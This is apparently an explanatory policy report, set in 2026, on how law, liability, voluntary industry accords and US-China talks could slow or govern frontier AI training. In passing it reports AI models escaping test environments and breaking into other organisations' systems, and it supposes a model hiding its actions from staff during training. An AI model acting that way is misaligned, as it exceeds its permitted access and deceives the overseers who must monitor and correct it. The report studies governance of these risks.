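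Courts are also slow. For a developer that discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $10 billion award due in ten years is equivalent to paying about $3.9 billion today. Weil replies that developers respond to the liability they expect, so a clear statute could influence them before any case reaches judgment. He would also require developers to carry insurance before they deploy a model, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers would then pay premiums before any court award, but the requirement would have to apply earlier than deployment to affect a training run.

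He argues against relying on regulators mainly because they know less about frontier AI than the companies do. Some of their rules would be too strict and others too lax, and a developer that followed them all would have little reason to look for better safeguards. Under strict liability, a developer benefits from any safeguard that reduces the damages it expects to pay, even one that no regulator has thought of. A jury also has evidence from the accident itself, which a regulator lacks when judging the danger beforehand.

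The economist Robin Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that regulation works best against concrete harms in stable industries. He thinks AI's harms are not concrete and its industry is not stable.

Embedded evaluators and compulsory testing could give regulators some of the knowledge they lack. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability and regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risks, whether a company can pay for the harm, whether it might never be sued, and administrative costs. Developers' better knowledge favours liability, but inability to pay and the chance of avoiding a lawsuit are severe problems for catastrophes. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that neither tool is always better and that using both is generally best. Weil would also keep some direct regulation,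 for example of freely downloadable models and of security against foreign governments' hackers.

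## The White House accord and the case against slowing AI by law

The US government has so far relied on AI companies' own promises instead of new liability rules or licences. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a one-page accord on how the companies should check their models. The vice president said he would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Opponents of slowing AI by law also argue that binding limits would help China or protect the largest developers from competition.

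### What the companies promised

The accord's six signatories were Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

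The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems get fixed.

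Suppose 40 days into the 90-day example run, a developer's monitoring shows that the model has started hiding its actions from staff. Under the accord, the company should fix the problem and tell the board committee. It can keep training in the meantime, because the accord sets no level of risk at which a run must stop, and the auditor can't order a halt. The auditor judges whether the company's controls work as intended, which is narrower than judging whether the model is safe.

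Each company also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor. Anthropic's June framework would have assigned evaluators to companies instead.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks its public promises. That could work against a company that falsely claims to have an auditor, but it would do little about one that hires an undemanding auditor.

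The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers this flexibility to government licensing, which it thinks tends to be too prescriptive. It also expects the audits to help courts tell a careless developer from an unlucky one, which could help someone like the freight company in the earlier example prove negligence.

### What the signatories have done since

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and said they "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then. A developer that began a 90-day training run on the day of the accord would finish it on 28 December, three days before the deadline for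 hiring an auditor.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten British principles for responsible AI development. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Microsoft signed them too.

The administration has not ruled out using existing law against the companies. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The group is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, and the FTC is investigating several of them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

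### What binding laws can do to a training run

Several laws already apply to frontier developers, but they mostly require disclosure.

| Law | Main duties | Can officials stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with most incident reports due within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Transparency about safety | No |
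| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | No, but the Commission can keep the finished model off the EU market |

SB 53 could slow training indirectly. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to stop training when a model shows a certain ability, and then carries on, California's attorney general can sue. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than six hours of chip rental for the example run. The developer can also rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

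New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped the ban. Even that ban would have applied only after training. Transparency laws such as Illinois's are also limited, because an incident report or audit may reveal a dangerous training run, but officials need a separate power to stop it.

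The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training starts. A company that expects to lose European sales might delay a run to make the model safer, but these powers are much less of a threat to one that wants the model only for its own research in California.

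### Federal preemption

Preemption means federal law displaces state law. Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the White House (2026) asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Congress had not done so by July, and the industry's October draft bill would have overridden some of those laws. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, could accept preemption in exchange for stricter federal rules, or make federal law a minimum that states can exceed, as Amodei wants.

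None of the state laws in the table can stop a training run, so repealing them would not unblock one. Preemption matters more for what states might do next. It could block a stricter successor to California's SB 1047 and, depending on its wording, weaken lawsuits like Florida's against OpenAI.

### Safety as an engineering task

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, has long rejected Amodei's warnings. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he said in June 2025, arguing that companies should develop AI in the open. In early 2026 he said that talk of doom scares people away from the investments that would make AI safer. On this view, slowing AI development also slows work to fix its faults. Nvidia sells the chips, which gave Huang a commercial interest in this argument but does not refute it.

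In The Blaze (2026), James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, applies a similar argument to the 2026 accidents. Anthropic's models reached the internet because staff had misconfigured the test environments. Engineers can respond with specific fixes, such as isolating the tests, restricting access and training models to respect limits even when other safeguards fail. Czerniawski also notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear that it would be used to produce fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive, and he thinks failed predictions should make politicians demand evidence for new ones. He writes that Amodei can slow down if he wants to, but that everyone else should keep building.

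The July accident is some evidence against relying on engineering alone. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. A rule requiring them to stop it would have helped, while a better tool might not have. Czerniawski himself notes that Anthropic found reckless behaviour by its models as well as faulty test environments. This evidence supports stricter testing rules more than it supports slower training. MacCarthy and Beier's claim that no sandbox would hold a sufficiently capable model would justify slower training, but it is a prediction. In 2019, critics worried about what people might do with GPT-2, whereas by 2026 agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

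### Competition and the protection of incumbents

Zuckerberg sees competition as a safeguard. In a 2024 letter defending freely downloadable models, he argued that if everyone has access to similar generations of models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to "check bad actors with less compute". A law that held back most developers could leave defenders with weaker tools than an attacker who ignored it.

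Using AI for defense works best when the attacker is a criminal using a model and the defenders are quick to use theirs. A hospital may take months to fix a weakness that a model finds in seconds. Defensive AI also doesn't help much against a model that its own developer can't control. These objections are reasonable, but neither side has measured whether more capable models help attackers or defenders more.

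Czerniawski adds that slowing AI by law might protect the leading companies, because they can more easily pay for compliance and influence common standards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". Economists have long worried about this problem, called regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee, often because they supply its information and future employees.

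Legislators can limit the cost to small companies by exempting them, as SB 53 mostly does with its revenue test. A waiting period that applied only to the most capable model would even help smaller rivals. But exemptions don't stop large companies from shaping the rules.

Voluntary rules have the same weakness. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's order on government access to models before release, according to Fortune (2026). Leading companies met officials at the White House in August to settle how frontier oversight would work. Smaller laboratories objected because the resulting framework was secret (Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)). A coalition asked the administration to publish it so that Congress could use it in drafting a law (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Under the September accord, the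 six signatories will also meet regularly to write standards, whereas Congress would at least have to vote in public.

### Hanson's regulator that keeps growing

Robin Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that a law aimed at a few frontier companies could not stay limited to them. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, though the rate could be anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold. The number of people who can afford a model of a given ability therefore rises quickly, and a regulator trying to control that ability has to watch all of them. The table applies his rates to the $430 million example run.

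| Annual fall in cost | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $143 million | $48 million | $16 million |
| Tenfold | $43 million | $4.3 million | $430,000 |
| Thirtyfold | $14 million | $480,000 | $16,000 |

Hanson's rates are for using models, not training them. Training has historically become about three times more efficient each year, so the top row is probably the best guide to it. Even at that rate, many more companies could afford the run after three years.

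Hanson also sees no clear line between AI and other software. Regulators often expand their powers even when technology is stable, so an AI agency might end up supervising most software and hardware. It could instead regulate only the most powerful models at any time and release older ones from control. But if its rules held back the leading developers, others would soon catch up and need regulating too. Because they would be in many countries, he thinks the regime would in effect need a world government.

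MIRI's draft treaty has this problem because its cap would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. Hanson's argument is much less damaging to a temporary slowdown, because a waiting period delays each new frontier model by a few months and isn't meant to keep any ability out of reach forever.

Hanson doubts that a pause would teach people much, since we mostly learn to control things by working with examples of them. This is a strong objection to banning the models that researchers need to study. However, today's models already have faults worth studying, and companies make avoidable mistakes when they hurry. One reader replied to Hanson that such mistakes cause nearly half the risk of an unregulated race. That figure is a guess, but Anthropic did fix thousands of security issues around the time it postponed its training run. It could have fixed them without a law, and perhaps without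 a delay.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Trump's main objection concerns competition with China. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that he responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium and that the companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that nothing else would matter if Beijing took the lead.

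Opponents of slowing AI by law also argue that if Chinese developers built the most capable models, American safety rules would no longer apply to the most dangerous systems, and an authoritarian government would control them. Amodei partly agrees, which is why he wants tighter export controls and rejects a full pause.

A race is a good reason not to fall behind, but it doesn't rule out every delay while the United States is ahead, and estimates of that lead give some support to this reply to the race argument. Another reply is that winning is worthless if the winner loses control of its AI. This second reply depends on a forecast that Trump does not accept, and he called the people raising such fears "very negative forces".

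### What Beijing says about a slowdown

The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), its editorial objected to three measures Amodei wanted: stopping sales to China of powerful chips and chipmaking machines, acting against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and making model weights harder to steal. Global Times argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

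China Daily, another state newspaper, suggested that the American companies wanted favourable policies at home and investors to stay enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, thought Amodei and his American opponents both wanted to contain China.

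The charge that Amodei wants to hold China back has some basis. In the same essay, he urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted agreements with authoritarian governments, but a country that has just lost access to chips may doubt that an offer to slow down together is sincere.

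Two Chinese government agencies, the Standardization Administration and the Cyberspace Administration, have acknowledged that AI might go beyond human control. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find that China's technology and policy communities are sceptical of a slowdown but don't reject it outright, and that the American reaction is similar.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

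American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At their summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Such a channel could have helped if OpenAI's agents had broken into Chinese infrastructure, because Beijing might have mistaken an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel.

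Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

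These steps are useful, but none limits training. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough at Shenzhen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Tests that both governments trust could still be a first step, since neither will limit its own models unless it can compare them with the other's.

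Export controls make the talks harder. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies could otherwise rent abroad. A rule further limiting China's access to chips took effect on the day the two leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The controls may lengthen the American lead, which would give American companies more time to slow down, but they also make China less likely to agree to do the same.

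### How long one side could slow alone

Recent estimates put Chinese models roughly half a year behind American ones. ChinaTalk estimates six to seven months, and Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. These estimates mostly compare released models, so they could miss a more capable one that a company keeps for its own research.

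If American developers slow to a fraction *r* of their normal speed and Chinese developers carry on at that speed, a lead of *L* months lasts:

months = *L* ÷ (1 − *r*)

| Lead | Full halt | Half speed | Number of 25-day delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 7 |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 8 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 14 |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 17 |

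The last row is the upper end of ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese developers who couldn't follow American work. In practice the United States would probably want to stop well before its lead ran out.

The total delay can't exceed the United States' lead, however the country spreads out its slowdown. Developers with a seven-month lead could halt for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen, and either way they would reach the next level of capability seven months later than planned. Amodei would like an extra year or two, but a seven-month lead would not allow even one year, and none of these estimates would allow two.

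METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, which suggests that American developers may already be moving faster than Chinese ones. If Chinese developers have had no such speed-up, American companies could halve their pace without losing any of their lead. They could no longer do this once Chinese developers had models that could speed up research as much.
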